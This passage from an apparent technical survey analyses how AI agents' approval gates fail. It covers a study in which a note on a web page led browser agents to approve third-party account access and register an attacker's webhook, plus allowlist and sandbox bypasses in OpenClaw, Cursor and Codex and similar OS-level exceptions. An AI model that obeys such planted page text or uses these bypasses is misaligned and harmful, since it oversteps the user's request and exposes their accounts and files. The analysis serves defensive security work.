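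*Clickjacking Revisited*, a later paper, describes five attacks on human perception that bypassed a proposed web standard based on the same ideas as this type of defense, with success rates between 20 and 99 percent. The low numbers in the table therefore apply only to the attacks that the 2012 study tried.

### An agent that presses the approval button

All three conditions of valid consent assume that a person responds to the prompt, but an agent working in the user's browser can respond instead. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested whether text on a web page could lead an agent to approve access that the user had never mentioned.

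In the main scenario, the user asks for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on that page presents an access review as an obstacle to the work and recommends the default positive option. The note links to a genuine consent screen on another site, where an outside application requests access to the user's account. In the other scenario, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The guide supplies the attacker's address for a webhook, so the service would automatically send the account's events there.

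Hossen built the agents on browser-use, an open-source framework, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 as the models. Both read the pages as text, without screenshots.

| Test | Runs in which access or the address went through |
|---|---|
| Attacker's note, no defense | 73 of 73 |
| Attacker's note, with a written warning to the model | 7 of 10 |
| Attacker's note, with a check at the service | 0 of 70 |
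| Harmless text in place of the note | 0 of 92 |
| The user's task names the action, with a check at the service | 73 of 73 |

The consent screen was visible and accurate, the requested scope even contained the word "privileged", and the click went to the right button. But the account holder never saw the request or made a decision about it. The service checked that the click came from the account holder's signed-in session, when it should have checked that the account holder had chosen to grant this access. The agent was therefore a confused deputy, acting on a request from the note's author.

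The webhook result is easier to dispute. The user asked the agent to finish the setup, and if the guide had contained a legitimate address, most users would have wanted the agent to register it. Hossen treats the address as unauthorized because the user never named it. That rule is sensible for deciding where an account's billing events go, but it is stricter than the ordinary meaning of the request. The consent runs, which make up 53 of the 73, don't depend on this rule, because a request for a summary doesn't include granting anyone access.

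The written warning stated that only the user's task, not page text, could authorize an approval. Hossen tested it only with Claude Haiku 4.5. On an earlier version of the pages, which labeled the note as untrusted and used standard consent vocabulary, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. With ten runs in each group, the true difference could be much smaller or larger, but the result suggests that a warning may work mainly when the page resembles what the warning describes.

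The service checks each request against a list that the software fixes before the agent reads any page. The list contains the application and account, or the webhook address, that the user's task names, and it is empty if the task names nothing to approve. The models behaved no better with this check in place. They sent 103 forbidden requests in 70 runs. There were more requests than runs because some models tried again after a rejection.

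Another test shows why the list needs this much detail. The user named one account, but the page requested access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, and the service refused each time. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch in all eight of its runs and sent nothing.

Blocking the click didn't always remove the attacker's influence. In 49 of the 53 consent runs that the check blocked, the agent's final answer listed approving the access review as a next step. A user who followed that advice would press the button themselves, giving the service a real click from the account holder. They would also have reason to trust the advice because it came from their own assistant.

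The perfect scores call for some caution because each scenario used a single note, and each group of attack runs repeated the same pages five to ten times. On the labeled pages, a less direct note in small print succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models may also resist better. Anthropic reports that in an evaluation it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, hidden instructions in 72 scenarios failed every time against three newer Claude models running with the automatic check. The two results are compatible, since those attacks aimed at plainly harmful outcomes such as fraud and data theft, whereas Hossen's note looked like routine office work.

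The service-side result depends on a correct list. In the test, a simple pattern matcher produced the list from two fixed sentence forms, and Hossen acknowledges that ordinary requests would need a separate component, which would make its own errors. An outside service would also have to identify when an agent is using the session and receive the list through a channel that page text can't influence.

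### Prompts that stray keys and agents cannot answer

The simplest defense against a misdirected keypress is to disable a prompt's buttons briefly when it appears. If Cursor ignored the Enter key for the first half second, the imaginary user who reacts in 0.3 seconds would no longer approve anything by accident. Someone looking at the keyboard or another monitor would need a longer delay, and Huang and colleagues note that unresponsive buttons have reportedly annoyed many users. A delay also doesn't stop an agent, which can wait until the buttons work.

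If a prompt doesn't take focus, its designer doesn't have to choose a delay. The prompt appears beside the user's work, and keystrokes keep going where they went before. The user has to select the prompt before answering it, much as the pointer had to re-enter the window in the double-click test. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026), a personal blog post, reports that OpenAI's command-line agent handles its questions this way. A question leaves the user's draft undisturbed, and the agent receives an answer only after the user chooses to send or queue it. The user can't submit an answer while the window is too short to show every option, which enforces something like the display condition. The post describes the agent's questions to the user, not permission prompts, but the design would suit both.

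Preventing accidental approvals can make deliberate ones less convenient. In *Enter key does not accept MCP tool call approval requests*, a Cursor user reported as a bug that pressing Enter no longer approved a tool call. If Enter works only after the user has deliberately moved to the prompt, they can still approve the call with one extra keypress, and text typed for another purpose can't approve it.

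OpenAI keeps Codex away from macOS security and privacy prompts. It also prevents Codex from operating terminal apps or its own window, because doing so could bypass OpenAI's security policies. Without such limits, an agent that could click anywhere might click "Allow" on its own request.

Claude Code's command-line version shows its approval prompts in the terminal, so leaving that window out of screenshots also keeps the model from seeing them. Hiding a prompt is a weaker protection than blocking the model's input to it, because a misplaced click can still land on a prompt the model never saw.

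While Claude controls the screen, pressing Esc in any app stops the current action, and Claude Code consumes the keypress so it never reaches the app in front. Anthropic says this stops prompt injection from using Esc to dismiss dialogs. It also keeps a user who presses Esc to stop the agent from cancelling something else at the same time. In the Cursor report about the shared shortcut, by contrast, one keypress did both.

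These protections cover prompts that the operating system or the agent's own software displays. A consent screen like the one in Hossen's test is an ordinary web page, so a rule about macOS prompts probably wouldn't apply to it. The service could instead require a response that the agent can't produce, such as a confirmation on the user's phone. Kodathala and colleagues built such a system, but in their experiments the phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted prompt on the same computer. An agent that sent a flood of requests still got an approval from a simulated person 45 to 60 percent of the time, because moving a prompt to another device doesn't ensure that it gets read.

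## How a narrow exception grants a broader capability

Some of an agent's actions never produce a prompt because the gate has an *exception*, a rule that skips or loosens the ordinary check for a special case. Developers usually add an exception because the ordinary check blocks something harmless and useful. But the exception tends to permit a whole program, window or type of command, which may let the agent do much more.

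*Reach* is everything an agent can do once an exception or approval applies, including whatever the permitted program can do. In Hardy's story, Tymshare's staff added the home files license as an exception so that the compiler could update one file, but its reach was every file in the directory.

### The argument from reach

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A gate permits an agent to use a program for some task.
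2. The program can do more than the task requires.
3. Nothing else limits what the agent does with the program.
4. The permission is therefore as wide as the program's reach.

Let D(p) be the set of things a program p can do by itself, and S(p) the set of programs it can start. Its reach R(p) contains D(p), together with R(q) for every program q in S(p). A mail program that opens links in a browser therefore has the browser's reach as well, at least for whatever opening a link can do. If L is the set of actions that all other controls allow, and T is the set the task needs, then

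what the agent gains = R(p) ∩ L

excess = the part of R(p) ∩ L that lies outside T.

Most app approvals cover a whole program, but a gate can permit something smaller, such as reading one window. A gate can also limit the kind of input. An agent that can click in a program but can't type can do only what clicks can trigger.

The second premise is nearly false for a calculator and obviously true for a terminal. Most desktop programs fall somewhere in between, and their position can change. For example, a plug-in can add new commands to an app that the user approved a month earlier.

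The third premise fails most often. A sandbox may block network access, the operating system may require an administrator's password, and a bank may require a code from the user's phone. Each of these makes L smaller. Training a model to avoid risky actions doesn't make L smaller, because training doesn't block those actions. The conclusion therefore holds only when L is large, so anyone reviewing an exception also has to look at the controls around it.

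Almost every desktop permission would be far too broad if judged by its reach alone, yet people use their computers every day without disaster. Reach is an upper bound on what can happen, and an agent working only for its user will seldom come near it. The bound matters more when a web page's author or another stranger can influence the agent, because an attacker will look for the most useful action the permission allows, even if ordinary work rarely requires it. Users can weigh an approval before they give it, but they often don't know that an exception exists.

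### An invented gate with one rule too many

The gate in this example is invented. An agent runs inside a terminal app, which is its host. The agent's text interface includes a Stop button, and the developer wants the agent to be able to click it when a task is finished. Another tab of the same terminal contains an ordinary shell, which runs the commands people type. The user has approved only a text editor.

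```
function decide(action):
    app = the app that will receive the action

    if app is the host:            # so that Stop works
        return ALLOW
    if app is in approved_apps:
        return ALLOW
    return ASK_USER
```

Suppose the agent is adding a paragraph to a document:

1. The model requests the typing action while the editor is in front.
2. The user clicks the terminal's other tab, which moves focus to the shell.
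3. The gate looks up the receiving app, finds the terminal, and allows the action under the first rule.
4. The agent's program types the paragraph into the shell. If the text includes a press of Return, the shell tries to run it.

The shell would reject most English sentences as unknown commands. A paragraph of technical documentation is riskier, because it may contain a real command on a line of its own. If that command came from a web page whose author wanted it to run, the agent would be a confused deputy.

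This failure doesn't depend on a check-to-use gap. The gate identified the receiving app correctly and at the right moment, and it would have given the same answer with no delay at all. It compared the receiving app with the host, when it should have compared the control and the action with the one click that the exception was for:

```
    if app is the host:
        if action is a click on the Stop button:
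            return ALLOW
        return REFUSE
```

| Proposed action | Original gate | Repaired gate |
|---|---|---|
| Click Stop | Allow | Allow |
| Type in the editor | Allow | Allow |
| Type in the terminal | Allow | Refuse |
| Click elsewhere in the terminal | Allow | Refuse |
| Type in a mail program | Ask | Ask |

A developer who tested only whether Stop worked would see no difference between the two versions.

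The repaired rule blocks other input to the host instead of prompting for approval, because the prompt would appear in the terminal, where the rest of the agent's text might answer it. The repair doesn't help if focus moves after the check, which is the race condition described earlier.

### A stored approval for the wrong program

OpenClaw had a comparable fault in a widely used feature. When its gate shows a prompt to approve a command, the user can choose "allow always", and the gate stores an entry so that the prompt doesn't appear again. Some commands begin with a *wrapper*, a program that launches another program, for example with a time limit or at a lower priority.

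OSV's *GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how OpenClaw handled "allow always" approvals for wrapped commands, which are launched through another program. In versions up to 2026.2.21-2, OpenClaw could store the wrapper as the trusted program. The agent could then use that wrapper to launch a different program without a prompt. A user who approved one harmless command run under a time limit had in effect approved any program the wrapper could launch.

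The gate checked the wrapper when it should have checked the program inside. Version 2026.2.22 stored the inner program for five known wrappers. If it recognized a wrapper but couldn't safely determine what was inside, it withheld permission (*failed closed*).

The next version needed another repair. BusyBox and Toybox each combine many small tools, including a shell, in a single program. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22175*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, OpenClaw didn't recognize them as wrappers before version 2026.2.23. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25121* explains that the gate therefore stored the path of the outer program, as it had before the first repair.

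Version 2026.2.23 also fixed a flaw that could let a command launch a different program from the one the gate had checked. According to OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026), the gate worked out which program a wrapper would launch and checked that program, but OpenClaw then ran the original command, which could launch something else. After the fix, OpenClaw interprets the command once and uses the result for both the check and the run.

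The next version, 2026.2.24, dealt with wrappers inside wrappers. The gate checked only a limited number of layers. The security company Mondoo reports that deeper nesting could hide a shell from the gate while the command still matched the list of allowed programs.

In March, more wrappers turned up that OpenClaw's code didn't know:

- Version 2026.3.22 added a utility that measures how long a program takes, according to Mondoo.
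- Version 2026.3.28 added one that records a terminal session, according to OSV's *GHSA-6pfc-6m7w-m8fx* (2026).
- The same version fixed a fault with what OSV's *CVE-2026-41380* (2026) calls "carrier" programs, where the gate again trusted the program that did the launching instead of its target. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32077* (2026) notes that approving one command could store a broader entry than the user intended. OpenClaw now refuses to store such programs under "allow always".

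BusyBox and Toybox were involved in another flaw in April. OSV's *CVE-2026-43530* (2026) lists the affected versions as 2026.2.23 up to, but not including, 2026.4.12. The range starts with the version that contained the earlier repair, which suggests that the repair left or created the weakness. OpenClaw then stopped trying to determine which of the tools inside the two programs would run. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw* advisory, the gate now treats both programs as opaque and fails closed.

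In May, version 2026.5.26 fixed almost the reverse of the original mistake. The gate needed to check both programs, but it could check the inner command without checking what the wrapper did. Corgea's *OpenClaw* advisory on CVE-2026-53848 explains that the wrapper still ran, so its own side effects could fall outside what the allowed command was supposed to do.

### Why a longer list didn't solve it

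OpenClaw's code recognized only some wrappers. When a command used one of these, the gate stored the inner program. For every other command, it treated the first program as the one that mattered. An unrecognized wrapper therefore got the widest possible permission, because the gate treated it as an ordinary program.

To close that hole, the list has to include every wrapper, meaning every program on any user's computer that can launch another, and anyone can write a new one. Failing closed didn't help in these cases because the gate failed closed only after it had recognized a wrapper.

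The list of wrappers named the dangerous cases, so a missing entry resulted in permission. A list of permitted programs, which is what "Allow always" sounds like, would be safe when incomplete because a missing entry would only cause a prompt. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.2.23* accordingly classifies the first BusyBox flaw under the standard category "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs". The April repair reversed the default for two programs, so the gate no longer treats a command as harmless when it can't determine what will run.

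In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) trace a larger group of flaws to the same assumption, that the code could identify a command by analyzing its text. But what a command does also depends on how the shell reads it, which abbreviated options the program accepts, and what settings are in force. They examined 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026, of which 77 concerned the part of OpenClaw that decides whether a command may run.

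OpenClaw attracted unusually many researchers, so the 77 advisories don't establish that its gate was worse than other agents' gates. Gate advisories fell from 24.2 percent of the total in February to 16.4 percent in April as researchers found more flaws elsewhere in the software.

*ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, compares OpenClaw's approval flaws to check-to-use races. The comparison fits the cases where OpenClaw checked one version of a command and ran another. It fits the original wrapper flaw less well, because nothing changed between the check and the run of the second command. The gate applied an earlier approval to a new command. More usefully, the paper observes that nobody has written a formal specification of a correct approval for any agent system. Without one, a developer can fix each reported mismatch and still not know how many remain.

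Even a perfect list of wrappers would leave some programs with a very wide reach. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* documentation, an allowlist entry covers a program with any arguments unless the entry restricts them. An unrestricted entry for Python therefore covers every script Python is given. An optional setting requires separate approval when the code is written into the command itself. Another feature automatically allows programs mentioned by installed skills, which are packages of instructions for the agent. The documentation calls this "an implicit convenience allowlist" and advises users who want strict control to leave it off.

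Approvals for individual commands are narrower. On a connected machine, OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact command and the folder. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to tie the approval to that file, and it won't run the script if the file has since changed. According to the documentation, this can't cover every way a program might load code.

OpenClaw's maintainers treat signed-in operators as trusted and describe approvals as protection against accidents, not as a boundary between users. On that view, the wrapper flaws matter mainly when someone less trusted can influence a command. This reasonably limits their severity for a person who only gives the agent simple instructions, but not for someone whose agent reads web pages and messages from strangers.

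### Loosened rules in built-in browsers

Exceptions can also weaken a program whose ordinary protections are strong. Browsers normally stop a web page from running commands on the computer, stop a local file from reading other local files, and keep control of the address bar. Several coding tools include a browser so that an agent can preview a project or read a page. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that Forever Security examined five of these browsers in 2026 and found that one of the three protections failed in each.

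| Product | Rule | What went wrong | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A page can't run commands | The agent took a hidden command from a page and ran it after one keypress | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Only the browser writes the address bar | The app let a page supply its own address and checked only that it looked like one | Fixed on 13 October |
| Claude Desktop | A local file can't read other files | The folder check covered the page but not a background script it started | Not among the flaws listed as open |
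| VS Code | A local file can't read other files | The folder check covered the page but not a background script it started | Open |
| Codex | A local file can't read other files | The browser had no folder check | Open |

Claude Desktop and VS Code let a local page read files because a page in a project often needs images and code from the same folder. Both checked whether the page itself stayed inside the project folder, but they should have applied the same limit to everything the page could start. In the notation above, the check limited D(p) but not S(p), so the page could reach every file the developer could read.

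Copilot checked whether the supplied text was formatted like a web address, when it should have checked whether it matched the address of the open page. This let the researchers display GitHub's login address above a fake GitHub sign-in form. The agent's own list of tabs repeated the false address, so the user couldn't have detected the deception by asking the agent.

Besides the browser, Cursor's case also depended on a page that showed the developer a harmless-looking setup button while giving the agent different text to act on. The agent asked before running the command, but its sandbox didn't contain the command in the test. The attack relied on the model's choices, so it didn't work every time.

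Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports, saying the developer had agreed to trust the project folder. But Anthropic accepted a report from another company, Noma Security, that arrived a day later. OpenAI had not replied to Forever's report of 27 July.

The trust prompt is a better defense for some actions than for others. A developer who builds and runs an unfamiliar project already gives its code broad access to the computer, so a page that reads files may add little risk. But people also open projects just to look at them, and they can preview a report without running the project's code. Gal Weizman of Forever argues that the prompt gives no practical protection because everyone accepts it to make the tool usable. The article has no measurements to support "everyone", but the studies of careless approvals discussed earlier make his concern credible.

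### Commands that Cursor didn't count as programs

Cursor's gate treated *shell built-ins*, commands that the shell runs itself without starting another program, as a special case. In one of Cursor's modes, the agent can run commands from a list without asking. Before version 2.3, certain built-ins could run in this mode even though they weren't on the list and nobody had approved them, according to NVD's entry for CVE-2026-22708.

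*The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) traces the flaw to a check on Cursor's servers that tested whether a command was an executable program. Shell built-ins are not executable programs, so the check marked them as safe, and they ran even when the user's allowlist was empty.

Setting a value in the shell can be dangerous because programs read some of these values, called *environment variables*, when they start, and a few determine which other program a tool will use. An attacker whose text influenced the agent could have it change a variable and then wait for an ordinary command that the user trusted. Lisichkin also found that some shell built-ins could write files or run code directly.

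Cursor checked whether a command counted as a program, when it should have checked what the command could change. A built-in that changed a variable could affect every later command that read it. Matching approvals for those later commands more narrowly wouldn't necessarily have helped, because a trusted command could match the approved text exactly and appear in full in the prompt, yet do something else because of the changed variable.

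Cursor used to allow commands that its parser couldn't classify, but now it asks the user about them. OpenClaw's April repair made a similar change. Lisichkin reported the Cursor flaw on 11 August 2025, and the public record appeared about five months later. MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 7.2 out of 10 and includes a US government assessment from the day of publication that recorded no exploitation.

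The same list had failed before. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) describes a flaw fixed in version 1.3, and HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes another that affected versions from 1.3.4 up to, but not including, 2.0. In both cases, an unapproved command could run as part of a permitted one because the gate interpreted the text differently from the shell.

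Lisichkin concludes that coding agents should abandon such lists and run commands in isolation. The three flaws are good evidence that a list shouldn't be the only barrier between a stranger's text and the user's computer, and Cursor describes its own list as "best-effort". They are weaker evidence for abandoning lists, since a list can still save the user from repeatedly approving the same routine command. Isolation also needs exceptions, or the agent couldn't change any of the user's files.

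### A sandbox boundary that the model could move

Codex's command-line version had a flaw in one of those exceptions. Its sandbox prevents commands from writing files, except inside a folder called the writable root. The model can choose the working directory that commands run from.

OSV's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025), which reproduces the advisory published on GitHub, reports that Codex could treat a working directory that the model chose as the writable root, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session. The check compared each write with the model's folder when it should have used the user's.

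The directory name specified where the command should run and also determined what the command had permission to change. The model had a legitimate reason to choose the location but not the permissions. In the argument from reach, the sandbox is part of L, the limit supplied by other controls, so here the agent could choose part of L.

NVD's *CVE-2025-59532* lists Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 as affected. Version 0.39.0 bases the boundary on where the user started the session, and the flaw is also fixed in version 0.4.12 of the editor extension. The advisory rates the flaw 8.6 out of 10 because it allowed file changes and commands wherever the Codex process had permission.

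The sandbox still restricted network access, which limited the permission's immediate danger. It did less to reduce the later danger, because a sandboxed command might still alter a file that another program would then run outside the sandbox with network access.

The advisory describes a bug and doesn't mention an attack. Codex would have been a confused deputy only if someone else's text had led the model to pick the directory.

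### Documented special cases

The reach test also applies to vendor-documented exceptions that nobody has reported as flawed. The cases below come from Anthropic's manuals and from OpenAI's as of May 2026. A manual describes how a product should behave, so the last column lists what a tester should examine, not evidence of a fault.

| Special case | Stated limit | Reach to examine |
|---|---|---|
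| Claude in browsers and trading platforms | View only | Reading anything the app displays |
| Claude in terminals and code editors | Clicking and scrolling only | Anything a button or menu can start |
| Claude in Finder, the Mac's file manager | Approval for the session, with a warning | Files, the desktop and the Dock |
| Codex in terminal apps and in Codex itself | Screen control banned | Other apps that can run commands |
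| Codex on a locked Mac | Short, supervised unlocking | Permitted apps while the user is away |

Users can't change Claude's level of control over an app. Limiting browsers to view-only access prevents Claude from pressing a payment button through screen control, but text in the browser can still influence what Claude does in another app.

The click-only rule is a weaker safeguard in a code editor than in a terminal, because an editor often has a button that runs the current project. What that button can do depends on the project's code, which Claude Code may have edited through its ordinary file tools under a separate approval. Anthropic warns users that approving a terminal or code editor is "Equivalent to shell access", even though Claude can only click there. The warning may be broader than the restriction requires, but it is safer than assuming clicks can't do much.

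Approving Finder lets Claude click the desktop and the Dock as well as Finder's windows. A user who wants one icon moved therefore grants access to an app that carries the warning "Can read or write any file". Claude can open other apps from the Dock but needs separate approval to control each one. Even so, an app can act as soon as it starts or opens a file, without further input from Claude. The warning accurately describes how broad the access is but doesn't limit it.

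Anthropic describes the general limitation in its manual for the desktop app. Users can list apps that Claude may not use, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may still affect a denied app through an allowed one. This is S(p) again, and a list of denied apps can't remove it unless the gate also controls what the allowed apps do to each other.

OpenAI's ban on terminals follows from the same reasoning, since Codex's sandbox and approval settings cover its ordinary shell commands but wouldn't cover text typed into a separate terminal app. With a ban, no one has to decide which clicks in a terminal are safe, but the gate must still recognize which apps can run commands. The OpenClaw advisories are a reason to test that with more than the best-known terminals. An automation app, for instance, can run commands without looking like a terminal.

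Locked use is the most carefully limited of these cases. A locked Mac normally accepts no work on the desktop until someone signs in. If the user turns locked use on, Codex can temporarily unlock the Mac for a task that the user starts from a connected device. OpenAI installs a component that takes part in the Mac's unlocking process, which is a lot of authority for a convenience feature, and then restricts it in several ways:

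- Codex checks that the unlock attempt belongs to an active, trusted task that uses screen control.
- The permission is short-lived and covers only the current attempt.
- Other apps and local processes can't use it to unlock the computer.
- Codex covers every display while the desktop is unlocked.
- If someone touches the keyboard or mouse, Codex locks the Mac again and pauses automatic unlocking until the user unlocks it by hand.

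Unlike OpenClaw's stored wrappers and the invented gate, these limits specify who may use the exception, for which action, and for how long. They protect mainly against another person or program taking advantage of the unlocked computer. They do less to restrict Codex itself, whose actions there depend on its app approvals. Codex can presumably still use any app on the user's "Always allow" list, even just after reading a misleading web page.

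OpenAI also advises users to stay present when a task involves accounts, payments or credentials. Someone who has walked away from a locked Mac can't easily do that, so it makes sense to remove the apps that handle those things from the "Always allow" list before turning on locked use.

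## The same kind of exception in sudo, Windows, macOS and Android

Overly broad exceptions are much older than AI agents. Administrators and operating-system vendors have often let a trusted program skip a check for a good reason, then found that someone less trusted could control what the program did next.

### An editor that can start a shell

On Linux and similar systems, sudo lets users run selected commands with an administrator's rights. An administrator who wants a colleague to maintain one settings file might write a rule that lets the colleague open it in a particular editor as administrator. But many editors can start a shell, and the shell inherits the editor's rights, so the colleague can run any command as administrator.

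sudo compares the user, the machine and the command with the rule, and all three match. It doesn't establish what the editor can do once it is running. According to Debian's *sudoers*, the manual for these rules, a program started through sudo "is free to do whatever it pleases". Mail programs and the viewers people use for long files can often start shells too, so it is rarely practical to permit only programs that can't. A rule that permits everything except shells also fails, because a renamed copy of a shell no longer matches it. OpenClaw's list of wrappers had the same weakness.

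Some of sudo's options limit what the editor can start, and noexec stops it from starting any other program. Version 1.9.8 added intercept, which checks each new command against the rules. Sudo (2021) presented intercept as a step beyond logging because it can stop a command from running. Some programs malfunction under intercept, and it can't catch commands built into the shell, which Cursor's gate also overlooked. It also has a check-to-use gap, because a user may be able to change a command after sudo has checked it. Since version 1.9.12, one of intercept's two methods checks the command again just before the new program runs.

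These options limit which programs the editor can start, S(p) in the argument from reach, but not what it can do by itself, D(p). An editor running as administrator can still overwrite files unrelated to the colleague's job.

A better repair is sudoedit, which makes a temporary copy of the permitted file, runs the editor on the copy with the colleague's own rights, and then updates the original. The editor can still start a shell, but the shell has only the colleague's rights. If the colleague can change the folder that holds the file, they could redirect the update by replacing the file with a link to another one, much as in GhostApproval, so sudoedit now refuses to edit files in such folders by default. But it doesn't check the file's new contents, so if the file lists programs that the system later runs as administrator, a colleague who can edit it can still run anything as administrator.

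### Microsoft programs that skip the prompt

User Account Control (UAC) gives a Windows administrator's programs ordinary rights until one of them needs more, and then asks the user for consent. Many people disliked the frequent prompts in Windows Vista. From Windows 7 on, selected Microsoft programs could gain administrator rights without a prompt. Windows checked that the program's file was marked for this treatment, signed by Microsoft and stored in a protected system folder.

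Those checks show that the program is genuine, but an untrusted source can still influence what a genuine program does. Under UAC, a program with administrator rights uses the same personal folders and stored settings (the user's profile) as the user's ordinary programs. An ordinary program could therefore change a setting that determined what the privileged program loaded or ran. Windows should have checked those settings and everything else that determined what would run with administrator rights.

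Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero (2026), describes a closely related case. Windows has a Disk Cleanup task that runs with administrator rights and that ordinary programs can start without a prompt. Windows found the task's program through an environment variable that an ordinary program could change. People had used this flaw several times to bypass UAC, and it still worked in the version of UAC's successor that the team tested.

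That successor, Administrator Protection, is meant to be a security boundary, which UAC was not. It runs administrator programs under a separate account with its own profile, and it prompts the user even for the programs that UAC elevated silently. Google Project Zero found nine bypasses, all of which Microsoft has since fixed.

### Accessibility tools that control privileged windows

Five of the nine came from an older exception called UI Access. Before Vista, any program could control any window on the user's desktop. Vista stopped ordinary programs from sending most kinds of input to the windows of administrator programs. That would have shut out people who depend on a screen reader or on-screen keyboard, so Windows lets a program with UI Access read and operate those windows. It grants UI Access without a prompt, since the user may need the tool to answer the prompt.

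Before granting a program UI Access, Windows checks that the program's file declares a need for it, carries a signature that the computer trusts, and is in a folder that only administrators can change. Any trusted signature is enough, so a program can pass these checks without having anything to do with accessibility.

The permission also allowed much more than its purpose required. Sending keystrokes is already enough to run commands if an administrator's command prompt is open. But when someone with an administrator account started the tool, Windows also raised it to the same internal trust level as administrator programs. At that level, the tool could load code into any of those programs that had a window, even an invisible one.

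Google Project Zero found several ways to misuse this exception. The Windows On-Screen Keyboard passed all three checks, then loaded a component from a location taken from the ordinary user's settings. Windows checked a program's true location but started the program from the path the requester supplied, and that path could lead somewhere else by the time the program looked for its components. Ordinary users could also install their own signed program in a folder that Windows treated as protected. This last flaw involved no deputy, because the requester's own program received the permission.

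Microsoft fixed these flaws individually and also changed the design. Under Administrator Protection, accessibility tools now run with a reduced version of the separate administrator account's rights, so the ordinary user's settings no longer influence them and UI Access is harder to misuse. Google Project Zero cautions that anyone who gets code to run at the raised trust level can still bypass Administrator Protection.

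INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists another Administrator Protection bypass, published in June 2026. Some users may not have the feature. OffSeq's *Bypassing Windows Administrator Protection* listed it in August as disabled because of an unrelated compatibility problem, but this summary is partly automated and therefore weak evidence.

Vista's restriction on input should also apply to desktop agents, so an agent with ordinary rights generally can't click in an administrator program's window. A vendor could remove the restriction by giving its agent UI Access, but anyone who could influence the agent might then influence administrator programs too.

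### A list of apps that could click without permission

Mac malware has long used synthetic clicks, which are generated by a program, to press "Allow" on security prompts. Patrick Wardle's *Synthetic Reality* (Objective-See, 2018) describes how Apple first protected particular prompts by rejecting clicks from unauthorized programs.

Programs could get around this protection with Mouse Keys, an accessibility feature that lets people click with the keyboard. macOS converts certain keypresses into clicks, so when a program generated the keypress, the click came from macOS itself and the prompt accepted it. macOS checked the click's immediate sender, when it should have traced the click back to the program that caused it. Apple patched this flaw, and in 2018 macOS Mojave began to ignore all synthetic clicks unless the user had given the app permission to make them.

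The new rule could break older apps that relied on synthetic input, so Apple included a list of exceptions. The Eclectic Light Company's *What does the TCC Compatibility database do?* (2018) found that the list included specific versions of Steam, the video player VLC, World of Warcraft, and software for Logitech and Wacom devices. The permission these apps received didn't appear to match any list in the privacy settings, so users had no obvious way to discover the exception.

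*A Subtle Code-Signing Issue* (Wardle, 2019) showed that macOS did not fully check the apps on its list. It compared an app's identifier, version and developer certificate with the list, but its signature check skipped the program itself and the other files in the app. An attacker could therefore alter a listed app and keep its exception. VLC, for example, loads plug-ins from its own folder, and it still passed the check after Wardle added a plug-in that generated clicks.

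The comparison identified the app's original developer but didn't verify, as it should have, that the app was unchanged. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needed existing access to the Mac but no special privileges. The attacker could then answer prompts that only the user was supposed to answer.

Wardle noted that the flaw had already been mitigated but didn't explain how. Apple replaced the list on 5 June 2019, but The Eclectic Light Company's *Apple has pushed an update to Mojave’s TCC privacy protection data* (2019) interprets the change as support for more third-party software, so the replacement isn't evidence of a repair. Checking the complete signature, the obvious fix, would probably have caught the added plug-in, but a listed app could still have clicked anywhere, even if it only needed to click in its own windows.

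### Android apps that acted for other apps

Android gives each app its own permissions, but apps can send one another requests, so an app without a permission could sometimes get another app to use that permission on its behalf. This was possible because app developers left parts of their apps open to messages from any other app, not because Android's permission check had an exception of this kind.

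In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues examined 872 apps: the 16 core system apps in Android 2.2, 756 popular free apps and 100 popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it requested permissions and had an unprotected component that could run in the background and accept messages from other apps. They found 320 such apps, or 37 percent, including 11 of the system apps.

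The researchers then searched the code of those 11 system apps for paths from an open component to a protected operation, and built test attacks to confirm what they found. Five of the 11 were vulnerable, with 15 flaws between them. The researchers didn't search the other 309 apps this way, and their tool missed some kinds of path, so five is the minimum number of vulnerable apps among the 320 candidates.

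One of the five was Settings. When a user pressed certain buttons, the app's interface sent a message to another part of the app, which switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off. That part accepted the same message from any app. Android checked whether Settings had permission to change Wi-Fi, but not whether the app that sent the message did. Claude's Chrome extension had a similar flaw because it responded to a click without checking that a person had made it.

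Felt and colleagues notified the Android team, which confirmed and fixed several of the flaws. They also proposed a general defense called IPC Inspection, in which the operating system reduces an app's permissions whenever a less privileged app sends it a message. If P_t(D) is the set of permissions that deputy D has at time t, and requester R sends it a message at that time, then

P_t(D) = P_{t−1}(D) ∩ P_{t−1}(R).

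The sign ∩ means the overlap between two sets. If the deputy may use the camera and the internet, and the requester may use the internet and the user's location, the deputy keeps only the internet permission. A requester can't avoid this reduction by sending its message through a third app. To keep a requester's message from disrupting the user's own work, Android starts a separate copy of the deputy, and only that copy loses permissions. Apps that can't run as several copies can limit which apps may send them messages.

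The researchers' Android prototype stopped all the attacks they had built. But it would also have required extra permissions for some apps that cooperated legitimately. Beer Cloud, an app that found bars serving a particular beer, relied on another app to scan barcodes. Under IPC Inspection it would have needed its own camera permission, although it never used the camera itself. An app that recorded which songs the user played would have needed four more permissions. To avoid this, the researchers suggested that Android could ask the user to grant permissions temporarily, but they didn't build that feature.

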